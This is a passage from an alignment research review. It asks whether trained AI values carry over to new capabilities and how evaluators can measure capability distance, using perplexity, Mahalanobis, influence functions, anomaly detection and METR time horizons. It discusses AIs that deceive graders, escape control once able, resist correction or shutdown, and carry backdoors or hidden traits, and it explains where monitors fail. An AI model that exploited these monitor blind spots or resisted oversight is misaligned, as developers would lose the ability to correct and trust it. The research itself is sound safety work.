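Other researchers expect restraints to hold, because they think values generalise more easily than abilities. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) reverses Yudkowsky's central claim, arguing that judging whether an outcome is good is much easier than bringing it about. Byrnes, who sets out both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives the example that he opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody can do yet.

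In the locked database example, then, an assistant could learn not to use other people's passwords long before it could find any. Value training would still include very few graded choices about passwords, but that would matter less if the assistant judged the case correctly the first time it arose.

### Judging and producing

Millidge started from RLHF, in which one network scores the responses that another generates. The scoring network is often a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and developers rarely put much effort into training it. If such a small part can score responses well, the large model must already contain most of what the scoring requires.

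In arithmetic, too, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Millidge's own example is mathematical proofs, which are usually far easier to check than to find. He also points out that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

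These examples compare judging an outcome with producing it, but an agent has to judge actions, which also requires predicting their outcomes. Anyone can see that losing a customer's records is bad, but to see that deleting a particular folder will lose them, an agent has to know what the folder contains. A more capable agent should make better predictions, which supports Millidge's case for the agent's own judgement. This doesn't help a human grader whose ability stays the same, and no program can check whether a plan is good for people the way Lean can check a formal proof.

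Millidge thinks uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging than when acting. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad, and will usually do fine. This rule works only when the AI notices it is unsure. The assistant that learned to treat a file's creator as its only "owner" has no doubts that would make it stop and ask. Following the rule also means giving up more good plans as ability grows, because more of the AI's plans will be of a kind nobody has assessed.

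According to Millidge, people rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one. They fail because they don't know what they want or can't get it. Fraud is an exception, because the fraudster is looking for an offer that seems better to the victim than it is. Millidge accepts that an AI trained directly against a reward model can find similar weaknesses in it, especially if the AI is a much larger network than the reward model.

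Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If an agent considers ten harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If it considers 10,000, about ten will get through, even though the judge is just as accurate. An agent that picks the most profitable plan its judge approves may well pick one of those ten, even if it never set out to deceive anyone. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that recognises any use of someone else's password will reject all such plans, however many the agent considers.

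### Knowing a value and holding it

The second argument for optimism is that language models learn human values before they learn to act effectively for long periods in a complicated world, which is harder. According to Millidge, they pick up these values almost automatically from text, because people write a great deal about what they value.

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues that this order affects what a model will want as well as what it knows. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. A language model already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness when its developers begin to train its conduct, so the training can build on those concepts. A reader of Byrnes's post made a related point about detail. Ev gave people a few crude drives for things like food and comfort,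 whereas language models learn from millions of anecdotes that include other people's reactions, from court judgments, and from thousands of philosophy books.

Soares would accept all this but reply that a model can know what people value without valuing the same things. Carlsmith quotes the standard phrase for this, "the genie knows but doesn't care", and claims only that early knowledge of human values makes the right motives more likely. That seems correct, but a model also learns from text how flatterers and swindlers succeed, and training could build its motives on those concepts instead.

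An essay from Goodfire AI, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, gives a reason to fear that alignment will generalise well. Training favours whatever scores best, and a model with good values may not score best. A model with something like human empathy might pause partway through ten million calculus problems to wonder whether it should be doing them, and a more single-minded model would then outscore it. A sincere model would also lose points if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity. Developers who choose models by score would then reject the one they wanted.

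How much this matters depends on how much good values reduce a model's reward in training. The goal of helping people gives a model good reason to practise calculus, and an occasional pause reduces its reward only slightly. The problem is more serious if raters prefer flattery, because they then penalise sincerity whenever the two conflict. The remedy is better rating, which again depends on what graders can see.

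In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained one version of a model on documents that showed aligned behaviour and another on documents that showed misaligned behaviour. The two versions scored differently on tests that resembled the documents, but about the same on more realistic tests of chat and agent tasks. OpenAI describes these as early negative results and hopes that other versions of the method will work better. The results count against the idea that reading about good conduct is enough to produce it, but they don't test Millidge's claim about understanding. Millidge says that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error.

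### Broad concepts and near misses

The locked-data case shows why it could matter a lot whether a model holds its values as broad concepts. Suppose one assistant has learned never to open a file with "password" in its name, and another has learned never to use access that nobody gave it. If every password in training sits in a file with that name, graders can't tell the two apart. Later, both become able to take over a session that an administrator left open, which neither could do during value training. The second assistant's rule forbids this, but the first's doesn't. If a model's values are broad like the second assistant's, even a large capability distance may do no harm.

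Simple drives can carry over as well. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that people still avoid injury, although they now have to watch for cars. Pain still accompanies injury, but sweetness has become a less reliable sign of good food. Whether a value carries over therefore depends on how well the thing it responds to still tracks the thing its designer cared about.

Developers can't be sure they have instilled exactly the concept they intended, but Carlsmith doubts that they need to. He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI may still be honest in the new cases that matter. Two people can disagree about whether a far-fetched trick counts as a lie and both be trustworthy in practice. Similarly, an image classifier can misclassify an altered picture that wouldn't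 fool a person, and still recognise most new photographs of cats.

He contrasts recognising a cat in a new photograph with creating the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat causes much more trouble in the second task, because searching for an extreme finds the places where the concept is wrong. Whether slightly wrong values are good enough therefore depends on how an AI uses them.

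### How human-like must the motives be?

Carlsmith is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would want a world that is worthless to people and would be able to create it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have strange drives, and he accepts that an AI that reshapes the whole future according to its own values would need almost exactly the right ones.

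But Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. A refusal works like a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest sentence possible. For such a filter, he argues, an imperfect match with the human concept can be good enough. By "human-like" he means that the AI's motives are based on human concepts, whatever the AI wants. An AI obsessed with paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched the human one.

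Writers on AI risk have long argued that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures under extreme optimisation. Carlsmith knows of no comparable argument about restraints. Such an argument would have to show that an AI which behaved as intended in training, but whose restraints differ slightly from the intended ones, will probably seek power in catastrophic ways. Showing that it behaves unusually on some inputs would not be enough, because those inputs may never occur and the behaviour may be harmless.

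A filter, like the judge that wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, still has to withstand the agent's search for a good plan. Carlsmith considers this one of the two main difficulties. If an AI works hard towards a distant goal and its restraints block one harmful route, it may find a similar route that they don't block. The other difficulty is how much weight to give the restraints. An AI with too weak an aversion to lying will lie when the stakes are high enough, while one with an absolute aversion may become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie. Carlsmith favours a strong but limited aversion, but this leaves open how strong it must be for an AI with much better options.

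One reader objected that Carlsmith's whole approach looks at the wrong thing, because an AI that only wants reward will behave well while it can't escape its developers' control and should be expected to escape once it can. Carlsmith agrees that such an AI would defeat his approach, which requires developers to rule out deliberate deception before they draw conclusions from good behaviour. He notes that when models have misbehaved so far, they have mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen one conclude that its ideal world differs from ours and plot to bring it about. This is some evidence against the story in the book, but it is weak evidence about models that would avoid writing such a plan down.

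### Raising ability in small steps

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish between an AI meeting new situations with the same abilities and an AI becoming more capable, but Carlsmith treats these as separate changes. In a December 2025 talk, he compared working with an AI to working with a simulated human brain. You could get to know the person well before trusting them with an important job, but you wouldn't want to give them an experimental intelligence-enhancing drug on the day they started. He therefore wants developers to raise an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, and then to test and train it at the new level before giving it more freedom.

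Training at the new level reduces capability distance. Suppose developers repeat the value training with the later assistant, which finds the password in 40% of its runs. Another 5,000 episodes will contain about 2,000 graded choices instead of five, and the distance falls from 2.6 to zero. If the assistant leaves the password alone every time, then by the rule of three it misuses the password in at most about 0.15% of choices, or 0.06% of runs. The evaluator had wrongly inferred the 0.06% figure from the earlier model, but it is now justified, as long as graders notice every misuse and the assistant behaves the same when nobody is grading it. Carlsmith suggests that developers could keep sampling an AI's real work at random for training, so that the AI can't tell which cases they will grade.

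The small-steps argument extends this to a whole series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last. The reader of Byrnes's post who imagined steps of 10% cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computation needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. By that estimate, a 10% improvement takes about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as much computation, so developers are unlikely to make a huge leap by scaling alone. The estimate doesn't cover better algorithms, and the same reader worried about AI systems that improve themselves. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope considers two ways progress could speed up sharply, through AI that does AI research and through AI that gathers its own training data. He expects both to allow experiments along the way, because weak forms of both already exist.

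Capability distances add up over a series of models. If the share of runs that find the password grows 400-fold in ten equal steps, each step multiplies it by about 1.8, a distance of only 0.26. With 5,000 new episodes for each model, the number of graded choices rises from 5 to 9, then 17, 30 and so on, up to 2,000, so practice in leaving the password alone grows along with the ability to find it.

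Real steps won't be equal, though. In the earlier ten-skill task, improving one skill multiplied the success rate by 19 in a single step. A model that is only 10% better on average may have made several such jumps. The argument holds only if each ability that makes a risky choice possible improves in small steps, and a general capability score doesn't show whether this is so.

### When errors carry over

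Even small steps can lead far from the starting point. Let x be the distance between a model's values and the intended ones, in arbitrary units. Suppose each new model adds an error e in the same direction, and that testing and retraining remove a share c of the error inherited from its predecessor. Then

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)xₙ + e.

If each model adds an error of e and developers correct none of it, the total error after 25 models is 25e. If developers remove 20% of the accumulated error with each model, the total never exceeds 5e. If they remove only 2%, it reaches almost 20e after 25 models, so weak correction helps only a little.

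Pope notes that developers usually train a new model from scratch, so errors need not carry over from the old one. But developers also routinely use one model's outputs to train another. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, writes that removing the teacher model's visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because unwanted traits can survive in subtler patterns and stay hidden until something triggers them. These traits can also appear in one student model and not in another, so finding none in one student doesn't show that the others lack them.

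A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested that drift might tend toward resistance to change. An AI that accepts changes to its values can accept one that makes it less willing to accept the next, while an AI that resists all changes will stay as it is, so drift should eventually lead to resistance. Carlsmith answered that developers can counter this tendency, with help from cooperative AIs. In the equation, this means c must stay large enough to offset e.

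It may not, because graders find it harder to recognise errors in work that is beyond their own ability. But if, as Millidge argues, judging is easier than producing, graders could judge work that is somewhat better than their own, and each generation of AI could help to grade a slightly more capable successor. Carlsmith hopes that human researchers can eventually "pass the baton" to AIs that are better at alignment research and at least as trustworthy. This succession works only if each gain in ability is smaller than the gap between what graders can judge and what they can produce, and one untrustworthy grader could corrupt every later generation.

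Another questioner described a harder case, in which an AI invents a new kind of network during a race between countries and its developers have two months to put a million copies to work. Carlsmith conceded that safety methods developed for the old kind might then fail. Most of his hope applies to systems roughly like today's and to intermediate levels of ability.

### Byrnes's doubts

The first of three groups of optimists' replies that Byrnes describes is that people will keep working alongside AI and can say what they want whenever a discovery creates a new option. Byrnes agrees that this would prevent a sharp left turn, but he expects AI to learn by itself eventually. Asking the AI to explain its discoveries may not keep people in charge. An AI with ideas that nobody else has must choose which facts to mention and which comparisons to draw, and those choices can determine what its listeners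 want. Byrnes fears that nobody is in control if the AI has the understanding and people supply only the values.

A second hope is that good motives will survive autonomous learning. On this view, an AI asked to solve a protein-folding problem would apply its inventiveness to proteins and not to finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares has argued, in a discussion with Holden Karnofsky, that being inventive about proteins requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reinterpret what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts this. He considers the outcome neither safe by default nor doomed, and would want to know how the AI was built.

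The third is that developers can do better than Ev by making a chosen concept the AI's explicit goal. Byrnes grants only that such plans aren't certain to end in extinction. They would have to keep working over unlimited rounds of new ideas and options, and there is no historical example of a mind with a learned concept fixed as its permanent goal. People sometimes correct themselves, as one reader observed of societies that became hooked on nicotine and then turned against it. But those societies judged nicotine by standards they already had, which needn't be the ones a designer intended.

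Byrnes also doubts that an obedient AI would be enough for a good future. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and an AI that faithfully served their preferences would help with it, even though he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. This worry is about which values to instil, so it would remain even if values carried over perfectly.

He mentions one way to avoid predicting what an AI will come to want. People already hand the future to their children without knowing what they will do with it, and are usually comfortable doing so. Developers could likewise give AI social and moral drives resembling human ones and accept whatever it wants after learning and reflection. Byrnes pursues this idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he calls for a much closer resemblance to people than Carlsmith does. Nobody yet knows what code would produce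 such drives.

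## Why measures of input similarity miss new abilities

To test whether values carry over, researchers have to find requests that lie far from a model's value training. They have several ways to measure how closely a text resembles training data, but they designed most of these to catch unfamiliar inputs, such as a recipe sent to a program that summarises news. The measures work much less well when the text stays the same and the model reading it improves.

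### Word sequences and embeddings

The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words:

overlap = (n-grams in the prompt that also occur in the training data) / (all n-grams in the prompt).

"Send me the sales report by noon" contains five three-word sequences. If the training data include "Send me the sales report by Friday" but never "report by noon", the overlap is 4/5. A related measure uses KL divergence to compare how often each n-gram occurs in two bodies of text.

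N-grams miss paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data for items that match a benchmark question in content but not in wording. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

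cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A prompt's nearest neighbour is the training example with the highest cosine. Embeddings can err in the other direction, though. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on items that had similar embeddings but different content, scores on the benchmark did not improve. A prompt can therefore have close neighbours that taught the model nothing useful about it.

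Neither calculation uses the model under study. If the embedding network stays fixed, the sales report request gets the same score for the earlier assistant, which finds the password in 0.1% of runs, and for the later one, which finds it in 40%.

### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

Perplexity does depend on the model, because it measures how well the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens y₁, …, y_T,

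perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Low perplexity can be a poor sign that a text resembles a model's training data, though people often use it as one. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news and then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Its summaries of these unfamiliar articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. A random CNN or Daily Mail article scored as more unusual than a random BBC article with probability 0.424, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

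A more capable model usually predicts text better, so the perplexity of the sales request will probably fall. This makes the request seem closer to training, even though the new skill has taken the model further from it. Perplexity also falls for prompts that involve no new skill, and further training in a different style of writing can raise perplexity without adding any ability.

Ren and colleagues got better results from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They averaged the final layer's activations over all the tokens in a text to get one list of numbers, z. From 10,000 training examples they computed the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new text is

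(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. If the activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1 in two independent directions, a deviation of 10 units adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. With this measure, a text from a set of casual dialogues had a 0.995 probability of scoring as more unusual than a BBC article. For an article from CNN or the Daily Mail, the probability was only 0.651.

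The measure can miss even unfamiliar text. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that it assumes a single cluster of training examples, but data for text generation form several. A prompt that falls between clusters can then count as typical. In a translation experiment by Ren and colleagues, none of their methods recognised legal texts as different from the training data. The legal texts shared more individual words with that data than any other test set did, which suggests that activations partly reflect wording.

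To apply the measure to a new model, an evaluator has to decide whether to recompute μ and Σ. Suppose the new network behaves exactly like the old one but arranges its activations differently, so that z becomes Az for some invertible matrix A. If the evaluator runs the old training prompts through the new network, the mean becomes Aμ and the covariance AΣAᵀ, and

(Az − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Az − Aμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

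The distance stays the same, as it should. If the evaluator keeps the old μ and Σ, the distance changes even though the model has gained no ability.

But recomputing them can hide a real change. Suppose the later assistant starts planning a search of old scripts whenever it reads a request for the sales report. Its activations will shift for this request and for the 5,000 similar requests from value training, which the evaluator has just run through the same network, so the request will stay in the middle of the cluster.

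### Familiar prompts and odd ones

A monitor that flags the most unusual 1% of requests will therefore miss the sales report, whose capability distance is 2.6. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, give a real example of equally familiar inputs that require different abilities. They used posts from two online forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science. Models could easily tell which forum a post came from, but their accuracy fell to chance when they were asked whether it was written before or after noon. Similarity to the pretraining data was nearly the same for both tasks. If a later model learned to infer the hour from the text, its accuracy would rise, but the posts' n-grams and embeddings would not change.

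Similarity measures make the opposite error when an odd-looking prompt needs only old abilities. A user might write a request in the style of a royal decree, asking for the total of a shopping list. Few training requests look like that, but the model only has to add up prices. A developer who sends the strangest requests to human graders will spend much of the graders' time on cases like this.

Yauney and colleagues found little connection between similarity and success on BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of test tasks. Questions that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model answered correctly were no closer to their nearest pretraining document than those it got wrong. Across whole tasks, none of the thirty correlations between measures of similarity and models' scores was statistically significant. Which tasks counted as similar to the pretraining data also depended on the measure used.

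Yauney and colleagues tested models with at most about seven billion parameters, and they do not claim to have disproved the idea that similarity makes tasks easier. Similarity did matter when they kept the task fixed. Pythia's accuracy gradually declined as they translated more of each forum post out of English. Input distance can thus explain why a model does worse on one version of a task than on another, but it is a poor guide to how much ability different tasks require.

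### Which training examples affect an answer

Influence functions define nearness by effect instead of resemblance. They estimate how a model's answer would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. If f is the log-probability of the answer, θ the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the model's loss (its prediction error) on training example z, the influence of z is

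I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The last factor, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts this push for the curvature of the total loss, since parameters move more easily in some directions than in others. The first factor measures whether the resulting movement makes the answer more probable. For a large model, H is too big to invert exactly, so researchers use approximations.

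Grosse and colleagues applied this to an AI assistant's answer that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli coalition government. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages included a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal asks why its crew has to leave, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. The result was similar for a word problem about selling hair clips. The top passage for the small model was a legal text about the clips on a lift, while the top passage for the large model worked through arithmetic problems about numbers of friends.

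In larger models, therefore, the training examples that most affect an answer are more often related to it by theme than by wording. Two models can differ in which examples are near a prompt, even with the same training data. But for a simple factual question about inflation, both models drew on passages that contained the answer, and reversing the order of key phrases in a training passage reduced its influence almost to zero.

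Later work links influence more directly to ability. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on answers from models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Documents that showed how to do the calculation had more influence. A document that influenced one question about the slope of a line tended to influence others with different numbers. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

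Nearness can also change while a single model is training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a small network on facts about animals and plants. At first, the example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows, because the network was learning to tell animals from plants. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered its learning about sparrows. In Pythia, tokens that continue an earlier pattern began to influence each other more after about 128 training steps, as the network developed the ability to continue such patterns. This influence peaked around step 30,000.

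These results are only as reliable as the influence estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour correspondingly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining for a stricter test. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical feature or fact, confirmed that a model trained without those sentences failed on particular test items, and checked whether influence functions picked out the same sentences in the full data.

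In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten most influential examples for sentences such as "There are few cars" had the relevant feature. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, while a standard keyword search scored 100%. Models trained on less text did better on these pronouns. Many of the examples that lacked the feature were still indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, which may rely more on wording than large ones do.

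Another gap is that Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues measured the influence of pretraining documents, not of the later value-training examples that developers use to shape a model's conduct.

### Comparing what the models do

Measures of the prompt leave out everything the model does next, so a natural alternative is to compare trajectories. If the requests and the environment are the same for an old and a new model, both cancel out of the ratio between the two probabilities of a trajectory. The average log-ratio over the new model's runs is the KL divergence

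D = E[Σₜ log(π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ))],

where aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ everything that came before it.

This does register the password. The rise from 0.1% to 40% guarantees that D is at least 0.4 × ln(400) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.999), or about 2.1. But a change in prose style can easily contribute more. If the new model writes a 1,000-token report and its choice of each token diverges from the old model's by only 0.01, that adds 10. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to sort the runs by whether the assistant found a password, so they would already have to suspect that passwords matter.

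Researchers have tried distances between trajectories mainly to detect failures. *LPDS* (2026) gives a model many variations of one problem and measures the Mahalanobis distance between the activations for each response and those for correct responses. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies such a distance to a robot's control network while the robot is working. It treats each token position separately, which avoids a weakness of averaging. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this weakness with a toy example in which normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while abnormal texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to zero, so averaging hides the difference. It could also hide one password in a long run of file searches.

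*TrajAD* (2026) trains a detector for language-model agents on normal trajectories and deliberately corrupted ones. The detector finds errors that general-purpose models struggle to recognise. But a successful search for a password contains no such error, so a detector trained to find mistakes might well classify it as normal.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) comes closer to addressing the problem, but it is a proposal. It describes a hypothetical agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons change. Monitoring the agent's written reasoning could reveal the change, although the paper acknowledges that this reasoning may not match what happens inside the model.

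### An earlier checkpoint as the yardstick

A developer who has kept the checkpoint from value training can measure the probability it assigns to the later model's actions. A low probability would mean the later model is doing something it rarely or never did when graders were correcting it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses almost the same procedure to study reasoning. The researchers took two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and sampled 16 answers to each from a base model and from a version trained with reinforcement learning. They computed the perplexity of all the answers under the base model. The trained version's answers resembled those the base model was most likely to give, which the researchers took as evidence that training had drawn out existing abilities. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise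 found that answers became more probable under the base model as reinforcement learning continued. *SAGE* (2026), which changes the training to encourage exploration, obtained more answers that were improbable under the base model.

All three used the measure to look for new ways of solving mathematics problems, with a base model as the reference. Using it to look for new choices about conduct, with the checkpoint from value training as the reference, would be a small technical change, but so far it is only an idea.

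Perplexity would be the wrong summary for that purpose because it averages over tokens. Suppose a run has 2,000 tokens, and the old and new models differ only at the one where the assistant decides to open the old script. If the new model gives that token a probability of 0.4 and the old one 0.001, perplexity is only about 0.3% higher under the old model (a factor of 400^(1/2000)). Looking at the most improbable action would reveal the difference, but it would also produce false alarms, since the old model may assign low probability to any new tool's commands, even when their use is harmless.

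Researchers have done more to test distances between an old and a new policy as predictors of forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its starting copy, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and datasets, which would account for about 27% of the variation. Even a perfect predictor of lost skills wouldn't show whether a model with new skills still respects a lock.

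### Changes inside the network

A new ability might also show up as an unusual internal process behind an ordinary-looking request. Searching for such processes is called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested it on models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. The researchers fitted a Mahalanobis detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Because both sets were hard, difficulty alone couldn't distinguish them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried many kinds of detector on such models. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on all the models and tasks.

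These experiments test for a known quirk within one model. They weren't designed to detect an ability that appeared between one model and the next, and anyone using the detector for that would face the same choice of reference point as with any other Mahalanobis distance.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions instead of activations. It measures how strongly a set of trusted examples accounts for an output, and flags the output as suspicious if they account for it poorly. In language models, the method was very good at detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), even when an attacker had disguised the activations.

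A developer could try the same method on the later assistant's decision about the password, with the graded episodes from value training as the trusted examples. If the assistant left the password alone because of what it had learned from thousands of episodes about other people's files and accounts, those episodes should strongly influence the decision. Strong influence would be evidence that value training covers the new choice, even though only five episodes involved a password. If the episodes had almost no influence, the assistant's good behaviour would need another explanation. Influence estimates are not yet accurate enough to settle this. They can do worse than a keyword search at finding sentences with reflexive pronouns, and nobody has shown that they work for decisions of this kind.

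## How to measure the ability a task demands and the consistency of values

Evaluators need a scale of difficulty to measure how far a task lies beyond what a model could do during value training, because embeddings and activations don't show this. They also need to apply the scale to the right part of the task. In the locked-data case, they should rate the search for the password, because it leads to the choice and may be much harder than the request itself.

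### Pass rates and item response theory

The most direct way to rate the ability a task demands is by the pass rate of the checkpoint that went through value training. If that checkpoint finds the password in 30 of 100 attempts, graders probably had many chances to correct what it did next. A pass rate of zero is much less informative, because the checkpoint may fail all 128 attempts both at a task its successor will do easily and at one no model will manage for years.

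Item response theory, the method from educational testing behind the formula P = σ(a(θ − b)), can separate such tasks by using other models' results. For example, on a task with slope a = 1 and difficulty b = 3, a model of ability θ = 0 has a pass probability of σ(−3), or about 5%. The probability rises to 50% at ability 3 and to σ(1), or about 73%, at ability 4.

Two harder tasks might have difficulties of 7 and 10. The model of ability 0 would pass the first about once in 1,100 attempts and the second about once in 22,000, so 128 attempts will probably produce no success on either. A model of ability 8 would pass them 73% and 12% of the time, so its pass rates show which task is harder.

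Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together from a table of which models passed which tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) did this for several collections of tasks, including 170 tasks with human completion times. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task of difficulty 3 would take a person about 11.5 times as long as one of difficulty 0. The method can't reliably estimate the difficulty of hacking challenges that no model had solved, so *BRIDGE* left them out, and its scale extends only as far as the best available model's ability.

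### Human time and reasoning length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks directly by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reverses the usual direction of item response theory by using human completion time as a stand-in for difficulty to predict whether an AI will succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

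Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal ratios of human time don't represent equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

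The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. By January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR also averages only the times of successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47% but changes their estimated doubling time by less than 10%.

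By May 2026, METR considered time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. A task that takes a person an hour of judgement may therefore demand more ability from a model than one that takes an hour of programming.

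Reasoning length is easier to record than the time a task takes a human. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by how much a model writes before it answers, which also sorts them roughly by difficulty. Some models write more than others, so the paper groups questions by one reference model's reasoning length when it compares models of different sizes. It also splits each model's answers to the same question into a half with shorter reasoning and a half with longer reasoning. Accuracy is similar in both halves, so this comparison can show how behaviour varies with reasoning length when the question stays the same.

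Reasoning length can also overstate the ability a task demands when the task raises a question of conduct. An assistant may find a password easily but deliberate at length about whether to use it, and an evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the password was hard to find.

### Training history and rubrics

If developers have saved checkpoints, they can also record when in training the model first solved a task, which shows whether it gained the ability before or after value training. A single success is too weak a criterion, because a model whose success rate stays at 0.1% throughout training has a 99.8% chance of at least one success across 50 checkpoints with 128 attempts each. Requiring a minimum success rate, such as the 12.5% that Wang and colleagues used, would avoid most of these false dates.

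We can use a rubric to rate the ability a task demands before any model solves it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds, each rated from 0 to "5+". GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 test questions, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people.

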